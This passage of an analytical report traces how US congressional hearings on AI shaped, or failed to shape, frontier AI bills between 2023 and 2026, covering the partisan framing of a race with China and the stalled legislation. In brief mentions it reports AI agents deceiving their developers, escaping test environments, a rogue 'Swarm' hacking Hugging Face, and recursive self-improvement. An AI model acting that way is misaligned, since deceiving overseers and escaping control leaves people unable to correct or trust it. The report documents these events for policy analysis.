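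Leach's method explains some of these gaps. The paper reports no second coder, so nobody has tested whether another reader would sort the passages the same way. It gives examples without counting how often each theme occurred. Leach openly takes a critical view of the industry, and looked for understandings that relied on ideas of technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest. That search was likely to find the industry's influence and miss other themes, such as Yoshua Bengio's warning about loss of control. The study identifies the hearing for most quotations and links to the transcripts, so readers can check its account of who influenced whom.

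### Republicans and Democrats

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that calls itself centre-left, used an AI model to sort testimony from 28 hearings in 2023 by topic (*Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, 2023). It found that Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour.

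The coalition also reported that lawmakers moved during the year from deepfake audio and talk of a new federal agency to a "risk-based, sectoral approach", which deals with specific harms in specific fields. This resembles the "precision regulation" that IBM had requested in May.

The coalition has corporate partners, though it says they have no vote or veto over its positions. It had also taken a side, writing to members of the Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 about AI's positive effects, according to Chamber of Progress' *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*. An account in which Congress moved away from a new regulator suited the coalition, and its announcement gives no percentages to show how large the move was. The debate could also have come to look more sectoral without anyone changing their mind, because more committees took up AI and each asked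 about its own field.

The difference between the parties is easier to believe because it does not obviously benefit the industry. It also matches what individual members said. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a June 2023 House Science hearing, the Democrat Zoe Lofgren lists misinformation and discrimination first, then cybersecurity, and only later notes that some people had "even posited existential risks".

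By about June 2026 the parties disagreed over whether to regulate at all. The journalist Anusha Mathur used public statements and bills to sort 256 members of Congress by their view of AI for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of each party took the opposite view.

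Mathur calls the method subjective. She first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but when she checked with members, their staff objected that the label was too simple. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had said at a roundtable that without action on AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". He then sent Mathur a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and she moved him to the mixed group. A member's description of AI can depend on the audience, so a single dramatic quotation from a hearing is poor evidence of a settled view.

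### The Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, testified at three House hearings on AI between April and June 2025. In the institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), he describes an "AI Vibe Shift" since 2023 and illustrates it with two Senate hearings. He writes that the debate at the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing of 16 May 2023 was "fear-based" and that participants proposed new agencies, licensing and audits. At the Commerce Committee's hearing of 8 May 2025, the main subject was beating China.

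Thierer's contrast fairly describes what the chairs said. Blumenthal opened the 2023 hearing as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and voice cloning as harms that had already happened, and called the loss of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare". Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or "more like the atom bomb". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and criticised Joe Biden's executive order on AI for presenting the technology as "dangerous and opaque".

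The two chairs also drew opposite lessons from the history of the internet, each citing the period that supported his own approach. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not repeat mistakes such as Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Cruz praised the light regulation of the 1990s for producing jobs, investment and exports. *A view from DC*, a column published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that liability shields such as Section 230 were part of the approach Cruz wanted to revive.

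Thierer found the May 2023 hearing fearful, while Leach found senators too ready to believe the industry's promises. The transcript gives some support to both readings, because Blumenthal and Durbin each described great benefits and serious dangers within a few minutes. Thierer was also comparing mostly different people in 2023 and 2025. The official records list 13 senators as present in 2023 and 22 in 2025, and only Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, appears on both lists. Most of the contrast is therefore between two committees under different majorities, and does not show that any senator changed position.

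Altman testified at both hearings, and his message changed. In 2023 he "implored lawmakers to regulate artificial intelligence", according to a New York Times report that Thierer quotes. In 2025 he said that requiring companies to get approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous". Thierer thinks the new administration's attitude was probably part of the reason.

The image of a race had become the main way to justify a proposal, but senators could accept it and still disagree with Cruz about how to win. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "I am all for winning" and used the race to argue for government research funding, subsidies for chip manufacturing and a federal role in technical standards. She said the country could move fast "because we are going to set standards". Cruz, according to IAPP, called standards a "code word for regulation". Other senators asked about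 labels for AI-generated content, independent audits and privacy.

Senators applied the word "catastrophic" to different dangers in 2024 and 2025. In a 2024 letter supporting safeguards, four senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney, wrote that some risks from AI "could have catastrophic effects", and named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The letter is among the statements collected in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). Arguing against safeguards after the 2025 hearing, Cruz told Fox News Digital that losing the race to China would have "catastrophic" consequences, as Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports.

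### September 2026

Sen. Josh Hawley's hearing of 30 September 2026 gave prominence to two images of AI that had been in the background in May 2025, the defective product and the system that escapes control. Neither was new to the people involved. In May 2023 Blumenthal had said that AI companies "should be held liable" when they cause harm, and *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Hawley's office, had put company liability in its headline. But the harm they had in mind had changed. In 2023 Hawley's office stressed elections and consumers, and by 2026 he was talking about agents that crash hospital systems.

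Describing AI as a product may be particularly useful to a Republican who wants regulation. Hawley presented liability as ordinary American law, summarizing it as "If you break it, you pay for it". In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he called responsibility for damage a "fundamental principle of American law". He could therefore propose a new law without asking for a new agency or a pause, the remedies that colleagues worried about China found easiest to attack.

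Joni Ernst and Rick Scott, two of the four Republicans whose remarks Roll Call reported, still spoke mainly about competition with China just after three safety researchers had described AI agents deceiving their developers. Ruben Gallego questioned what he called "this whole China hypothesis", according to Liu.

Democrats mostly criticized companies' voluntary promises. Andy Kim warned that policymakers did not know the full scale of AI incidents because companies might never report many of them. Blumenthal said companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" by the accord they had signed at the White House the day before.

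Meanwhile, the administration was changing its own terminology, which a president can do without hearings. MeriTalk reports that Trump had directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI" in official documents.

### Cause or record

In 2025 the emphasis changed before the hearing. Trump had already repealed Biden's order and signed another that aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Senate Commerce Committee then announced, in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), that the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could "secure U.S. dominance", so the four executives did not have to introduce the theme. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress".

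Events had also pushed Congress to focus on competition with China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with leading American ones at lower cost, and a House Science subcommittee held a hearing about it on 8 April. Thierer, who testified there, wrote in an account for the R Street Institute that winning the "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress. China was already a theme well before DeepSeek. IAPP's *US tech panel wrestles with pace of AI legislation* describes lawmakers at a hearing under Biden as "especially focused on China".

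The influence of lobbying is harder to assess. On the day of the Commerce hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) that "Senator Cruz is right" and repeated his comparison with the internet. Business groups may have supplied Cruz's language or merely welcomed it. Campaign money is a plausible influence too. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that AI interests were putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections, which could explain why some Democrats asked Mathur not to call them critics. But that money did not prevent the turn against the industry in September.

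Public opinion explains the change in September 2026, weeks before an election, better than it explains the earlier one. Polls found Americans more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, which doesn't easily account for a 2025 Senate hearing devoted to removing barriers. Warnings from AI companies also fit the September change, although they worked partly by provoking opposition. By mid-September, according to The Blaze, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all agreed that it was time to "pace the frontier". Hawley used such warnings against the executives who gave them.

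Hearings may still have had smaller effects. They gave Hawley and Cruz a platform, and news coverage spread their phrases. They also put arguments on record for later use, including some made only in writing. The printed record of the May 2023 hearing includes a letter from the Chamber of Progress and a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, groups on opposite sides of the regulation debate.

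### Tracing a phrase from witness to bill

Separating cause from record would require following the same members over time and comparing those who attended a hearing with those who did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 of the 13 senators at a hearing had used the term "loss of control" beforehand and 6 used it in the following year. Among the other 87 senators, the number rose from 9 to 26. The first group's share grew by 31 percentage points and the second's by about 20. The most that could be credited to the hearing is the difference:

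(6/13 − 2/13) − (26/87 − 9/87) ≈ 0.11

That is between one and two of the 13 senators. Even this might overstate the effect, because senators who attend AI hearings are probably already more interested in AI and would pick up its vocabulary sooner anyway.

Another test is to trace individual phrases. The best evidence would be a distinctive phrase that a witness used first, that members who heard it then repeated, and that later appeared in a bill they sponsored. "Loss of control" comes fairly close. In July 2023 Bengio told the Judiciary subcommittee that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". Blumenthal, who chaired that hearing, and Hawley, who attended, later sponsored a testing bill that lists loss of control among the "adverse AI incidents" the Energy Department would have to study.

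But Bengio did not coin the phrase. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he and Russell had signed, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". By 2024 the term was common in international statements on AI safety, and the senators could have picked it up from their staff, the press or the closed forums. The bill's definition also covers foreign adversaries' use of AI systems as weapons, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Its sponsors seem to have combined several ideas of AI risk in one definition, perhaps to attract more supporters, and no single witness's testimony accounts for the combination.

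Other phrases do not seem to have come from witnesses. Cruz introduced "regulatory sandbox" himself when he announced a bill in his opening statement in May 2025, and by September the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* was promoting his SANDBOX Act. Hawley used "rogue" in a letter three weeks before his hearing. "Swarm" may have come from the incident itself, since Kokotajlo called the group that attacked Hugging Face the "self-styled 'Swarm'". The origin of "cold war" is unclear. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked Thierer about the AI "cold war" at the April 2025 hearing, according to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, and Thierer used the phrase in his own account, but it had been common for years.

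In 2024 Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that even if the chance of human extinction was one in a thousand, he could not ignore it while thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about it. He credited a scientist's reputation and public warnings, and did not mention a hearing.

Some of the September 2026 testimony would be easier to trace. Kokotajlo compared the human managers of future AI researchers to a board of directors, a comparison unusual enough to recognise if senators begin to repeat it. Paul Ohm's proposal would be even easier to trace because he limited strict liability to deaths, physical injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. If Hawley and Murphy replaced the recklessness standard in their bill with strict liability for those three kinds of harm, Ohm's testimony would be the most likely explanation.

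## What happened to the bills

By early December 2026, none of the main frontier AI bills of the 119th Congress had passed either chamber. As far as the public record shows, none had received a markup or a hearing of its own. Two reached the Senate floor, where a single objection blocked each.

### The ordinary odds

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. Members introduced roughly 16,000 bills in the 118th Congress, and 274 measures became public law, or about 1.7 per cent. The 117th Congress enacted 362 laws from about 15,000 bills, or 2.4 per cent. These rates understate how often proposals become law, because leaders attach the text of stalled bills to larger ones. But they also include many minor laws, such as those naming post offices, so they overstate the odds of passing major regulation.

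Suppose that eight frontier AI bills each had an independent 2 per cent chance of becoming law. The probability that all eight would fail is:

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

Prominent sponsors and support from both parties improve a bill's chances. Yet if each of the eight bills had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming law, the probability that all would fail is still about 0.43. The true figure is probably higher, since a president who opposes AI regulation threatens all the bills at once. A hearing could therefore have helped a bill's sponsors even though no law followed, and the steps short of enactment are better evidence of whether it did.

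### The 2023 framework and the testing bill

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023, after two hearings of their Judiciary subcommittee. It called for "a licensing regime administered by an independent oversight body". At the first hearing, in May, Sam Altman had recommended "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". No other testimony on frontier AI matches a later proposal so closely. Licensing was a popular idea that year, so the senators may have got it elsewhere, but the hearing put the head of a leading company on record as supporting it.

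The framework never became a single bill, but in 2025 the two senators returned to parts of it in narrower bills. One would let people sue over misuse of their data and bar companies from training AI on copyrighted works without permission, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. Another, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, dealt with testing. The senators introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to the official text (U.S. Congress, 2025).

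The testing bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over what the Energy Secretary needed to run it, which could include code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who released such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill provides no money for it.

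Licensing remains in the bill only as a topic for a report. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any "licensing requirements". By the time the senators introduced the bill, Altman had also come to oppose requiring approval before release.

The testing bill requires developers to take part and supply information, but no clause lets the Secretary forbid a release because a model did badly in a test. Critics nevertheless read the bill as a licensing scheme. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the programme as requiring approval before release, and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball still has a point, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so a slow department could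 delay a product without rejecting it.

The bill's definitions are also very broad. It would count as a loss-of-control scenario if an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that ignored a request for a short answer might qualify. A hearing on the bill would have been the natural place to raise such problems.

The bill's wording also shows that hearings and bills can influence each other. It listed "scheming behavior" among the incidents to study, a year before Marius Hobbhahn described scheming to Hawley's subcommittee. His testimony supported an idea that Hawley had already written into the bill.

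In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs a Commerce subcommittee, became a co-sponsor of S 2938. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. In June, LegisLetter's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed the referral as the latest action. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked party leaders for a vote, since neither senator could schedule one in Ted Cruz's committee.

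### The Cruz–Klobuchar talks

Cruz was working on a different bill with Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. According to Reuters, they were considering a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could ask AI developers for proof of their precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable.

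The negotiators also discussed letting companies challenge the government in federal court if it decided to block the release of a model it considered unsafe. The same part of the proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill stalled in under three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go, in which Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, publicly voiced concerns. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,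 2026). Cruz said that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", meaning the session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

There is little sign that a hearing led to this proposal. The Commerce Committee's best-known AI hearing, in May 2025, was about removing barriers for companies, whereas the negotiators were now discussing new duties for them. The attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings more likely prompted the change. The election calendar set the deadline.

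### Two attempts by unanimous consent

Other senators tried to bypass committees. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems and let the developers, not the government, decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

Paul said the kill switch requirement could reach AI throughout the economy, and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study would cause more delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, whose subcommittee held the "Rogue AI" hearing two weeks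 later. His question about doctors concerned the bill's scope, which members usually settle at a markup.

An AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also failed to advance because of a Republican objection, Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

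Sen. Mark Warner had set out his approach in July. His office's draft text (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing of frontier models before their public release. It defines a frontier model by its ability, with or without modification, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition reflects risk more closely than a count of computing operations, but a developer might have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it.

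### Proposals after the September hearing

The Hawley–Murphy bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is the frontier proposal most closely tied to a hearing. It would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them, according to MeriTalk.

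Paul Ohm had suggested amending the same law at the hearing on 30 September. But MeriTalk's account of Hawley's op-ed, published the day before, shows that the senator already wanted hacking law to cover both developers and users. Ohm could have influenced the bill earlier, since committee staff often talk to witnesses before a hearing, or Hawley's staff could have chosen him because he agreed with it. The hearing publicised the proposal, but there is no evidence that the idea came from it.

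Cantwell published a six-point framework, without legislative text, on 7 October, a week after the hearing. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Developers would have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself or other models without human instruction.

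Some of this resembles the September testimony. Hobbhahn had asked for independent testing throughout a model's development, and Chris Painter had asked for public reporting of incidents. A committee aide told Roll Call that outside testers might have expertise in whether agents could deceive their operators and escape from test environments. Hobbhahn's and Painter's organisations do this kind of work. But the FRONTIER Act had included independent audits and incident reports since July, and the Hugging Face attack was public knowledge, so Cantwell could have reached these ideas without the hearing.

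Cantwell's position had changed noticeably. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have NIST's AI centre develop voluntary testing standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) calls the new framework an evolution of her earlier work, as concern about AI safety had grown sharply.

### The House bills

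The FRONTIER Act has the widest range of requirements of any frontier bill in the House. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. Its requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

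*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, includes sponsors' statements about what led to the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's news of the escape from OpenAI's test environment, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited comments from researchers, experts and advocacy groups on an earlier draft. Neither mentioned a hearing. Publishing a draft and inviting criticism served some of the purposes that a legislative hearing is supposed to serve.

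The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, and the action history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists nothing after that. By November Trahan was rewriting it and considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited.

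Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, ties the bill directly to the OpenAI incident. Unlike Kennedy's bill, it would put the government in charge. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

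In September Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a far stricter bill in both chambers. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to speed up AI research, which some current models arguably have, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how many criteria a system had to meet.

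| Proposal | Who would act | Furthest step on record | Link to a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | A new licensing body | Published outline | Altman had proposed licensing in May 2023 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Energy Department | Referral to Senate Commerce | Loss of control was a theme of 2023 testimony |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Courts | Introduction | Followed a hearing on chatbots and children |
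| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Auditors and the commerce secretary | Referral to two House committees | None found; a sponsor cited the OpenAI incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Homeland Security | Introduction | None found; sponsors cited the OpenAI incident |
| Cruz–Klobuchar proposal, 2026 | Commerce secretary, perhaps courts | Negotiation | None found |
| AI Emergency Button Act, 2026 | Developers | Objection on the Senate floor | None found |
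| Warner's AI safety bill, 2026 | A risk board, in the July draft | Objection on the Senate floor | None found |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | A new agency | Introduction in both chambers | None found |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, 2026 | Prosecutors and courts | Introduction | Hawley promoted it at the hearing he chaired |
| Cantwell framework, 2026 | NIST and outside testers | Published outline | Similar ideas in testimony a week earlier |

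### Chatbot bills went further

Two bills on children's use of chatbots have clearer links to hearings and have made progress. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one of them, the GUARD Act, after Hawley's hearing with parents, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0.

At that markup, the committee softened a provision in an early draft that made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that risked having sexual conversations with minors. It also limited age checks to companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional support, and dropped a rule that chatbots remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but had concerns about the security of the data used to verify ages, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The frontier bills never reached the stage where members make such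 compromises.

Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which would require "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reports that, according to committee staff, the bill drew on recent hearings and advice from parents' advocates. Staff have a reason to overstate the influence of their own committee's hearings, but this is still unusually direct evidence that hearings influenced an AI bill. The Commerce Committee later approved the bill unanimously (EIN Presswire's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*).

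Hearings alone do not explain the difference. Lawmakers find it hard to vote against bills that bereaved parents support, and nobody argues that protecting children from chatbots would give China a strategic advantage. Neither bill has become law, and the two committees sent the Senate competing proposals for the same problem.

### Why there is no frontier AI law

Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025–26 and mostly favoured light regulation, but no law passed in 2023–24 either, when Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by Cantwell, did approve a bill to give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*). That bill got further than the main frontier bills did in the next Congress, though the institute's work was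 mostly voluntary.

Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a stricter bill in December 2024, too late in that Congress to have a realistic chance. They based it on their own framework and wanted a Commerce Department office to work with industry on protecting frontier models from misuse, including for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (Sen. Maggie Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In 2026 Republicans sponsored several of the leading bills, and Majority Leader Thune said guardrails were possible without losing the AI race. Party control affects which bills get a markup, but it cannot explain four years without a law.

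*White House opposition.* In mid-September, Donald Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. The administration did have a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators questioned how it worked. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, calls the administration's responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard".

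Trump's opposition will matter more in 2027. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With the 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats that Democrats have won, they would need this many Republicans:

House: 290 − 259 = 31

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11

No frontier AI bill has reached Trump's desk, so he has not blocked one directly. His opposition may have had an earlier effect by giving Republicans less reason to accept an unpopular compromise on a bill he would veto. Joe Biden had asked Congress to develop AI policies, but that did not produce a law either.

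*State laws.* Members who otherwise agree are split on preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. Companies and many Republicans want a single national standard, while many Democrats want a federal minimum that states can exceed. In July 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a provision by Cruz that would have restricted state AI laws for years. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) mentions the vote. In December Trump issued an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. Schatz and other Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block the order, according to Capitol Releases.

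Preemption can also help a bill by giving companies something in return for accepting federal rules. The original FRONTIER Act offered that bargain. Trahan's rewrite would weaken it, which may win over Democrats who dislike preemption but may drive away Republicans who joined for a national standard.

*Industry lobbying.* In June NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, criticised an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The July bill still contained independent audits. Another trade group, the Software and Information Industry Association, urged senators to reject the GUARD Act, but the committee approved it 22–0. These cases show that public lobbying can fail, but there is no record of how often lobbyists persuade a chair not to schedule a markup. The industry was also divided, with several AI company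 leaders asking for more government oversight by September.

*Disagreement over remedies.* The eleven proposals in the table would give the main responsibility to the Energy, Commerce or Homeland Security departments, a new agency, the courts or the companies. They also differ on which systems to cover. Hawley and Blumenthal count computing operations, Warner looks at dangerous abilities, and the FRONTIER Act uses spending on research and development. A count of operations becomes outdated as methods improve, and a spending threshold spares small companies but could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build. Senators who share a fear of escaped agents can therefore oppose each other's bills.

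Rivalry between committees looks more like a cause of delay than a reason no law passed. Hawley chaired a hearing on escaped agents, but his testing bill was in Cruz's committee. Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations, though she was the senior Democrat on the committee that would have handled any resulting bill. The clearest example is chatbots, where the Judiciary and Commerce committees each approved their own bill, so rivalry did not stop either from acting.

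The timetable also hurt the bills' chances. Most of the frontier bills date from July 2026 or later, and Congress then had an August break, an election and a six-week recess ahead. Rick Scott expressed a broader doubt to AP, asking, "Have we gotten election security done?"

The Cruz–Klobuchar proposal had the support of the majority leader and a committee chair, but it failed most immediately because of disagreement over its terms. Cruz and Klobuchar stopped work on it well before Trump could have vetoed it. Disputes over remedies and state laws are therefore the best-supported explanation for the outcome in 2026. White House opposition would probably have been the next obstacle.

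### Chip limits and state laws

Limits on chip exports had several advantages that frontier AI bills lacked. The Commerce Department already licenses exports, so Congress could change an existing programme. Senators cite competition with China to oppose safety rules, but the same argument supports export limits. Members could also try to get around the floor timetable by attaching chip bills to the annual defence bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the four they hoped to attach, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues.

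Adding a measure to the defence bill does not guarantee that it will become law. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. The 2026 attempt began before Jensen Huang testified, so his hearing did not give members the idea, though it could add pressure during the final negotiations.

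Meanwhile, states enacted laws on frontier AI itself. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, signed one on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. Both the law and the bill cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

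Both states had Democratic governors and legislatures, and neither needed a sixty-vote majority in its senate. But one-party control did not guarantee that a bill would become law, since Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill a year earlier. The law that passed relied mainly on disclosure, whereas the vetoed bill would have made developers liable for some severe harms. This suggests that a modest transparency bill has a better chance in Congress than a licensing scheme or a ban.

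State action may also push Congress to legislate. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that new state laws and greater public interest had made her more optimistic than she was a year earlier. Six more states came under full Democratic control in November, so companies may soon face more state rules and have a stronger reason to accept federal ones.

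### Plans for 2027

In early December, sponsors were still circulating bills and outlines, with little time to pass them before the Congress ended. Members will have to reintroduce them in January. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which will make her framework important even though it has no bill text. Her aide said it could become several bills and that she wanted support from both parties.

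Several House Democrats have their own proposals. Lieu intends to keep pushing his kill-switch bill. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for some company employees. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey wants NIST to set security standards for organisations that use AI agents. Scott Wiener, who wrote several AI laws in the California legislature, has won a House seat and supports safety standards that independent experts would verify.

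The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to stop the release of catastrophically dangerous models. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, has urged Democrats to pass bills and question technology chief executives at oversight hearings.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with a legislative framework that the White House published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity prices and respect intellectual property, among other things. As AP describes it, the framework does not include frontier AI risk, so Democrats who followed his advice might have to add safety rules to a bill about something else.

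Trahan faces a similar choice. House Democrats can pass her rewritten FRONTIER Act without Obernolte or any other Republican. Ending debate on it in the Senate will probably take at least four Republican votes, and she could lose some of them over a provision that lets states go further than federal law.
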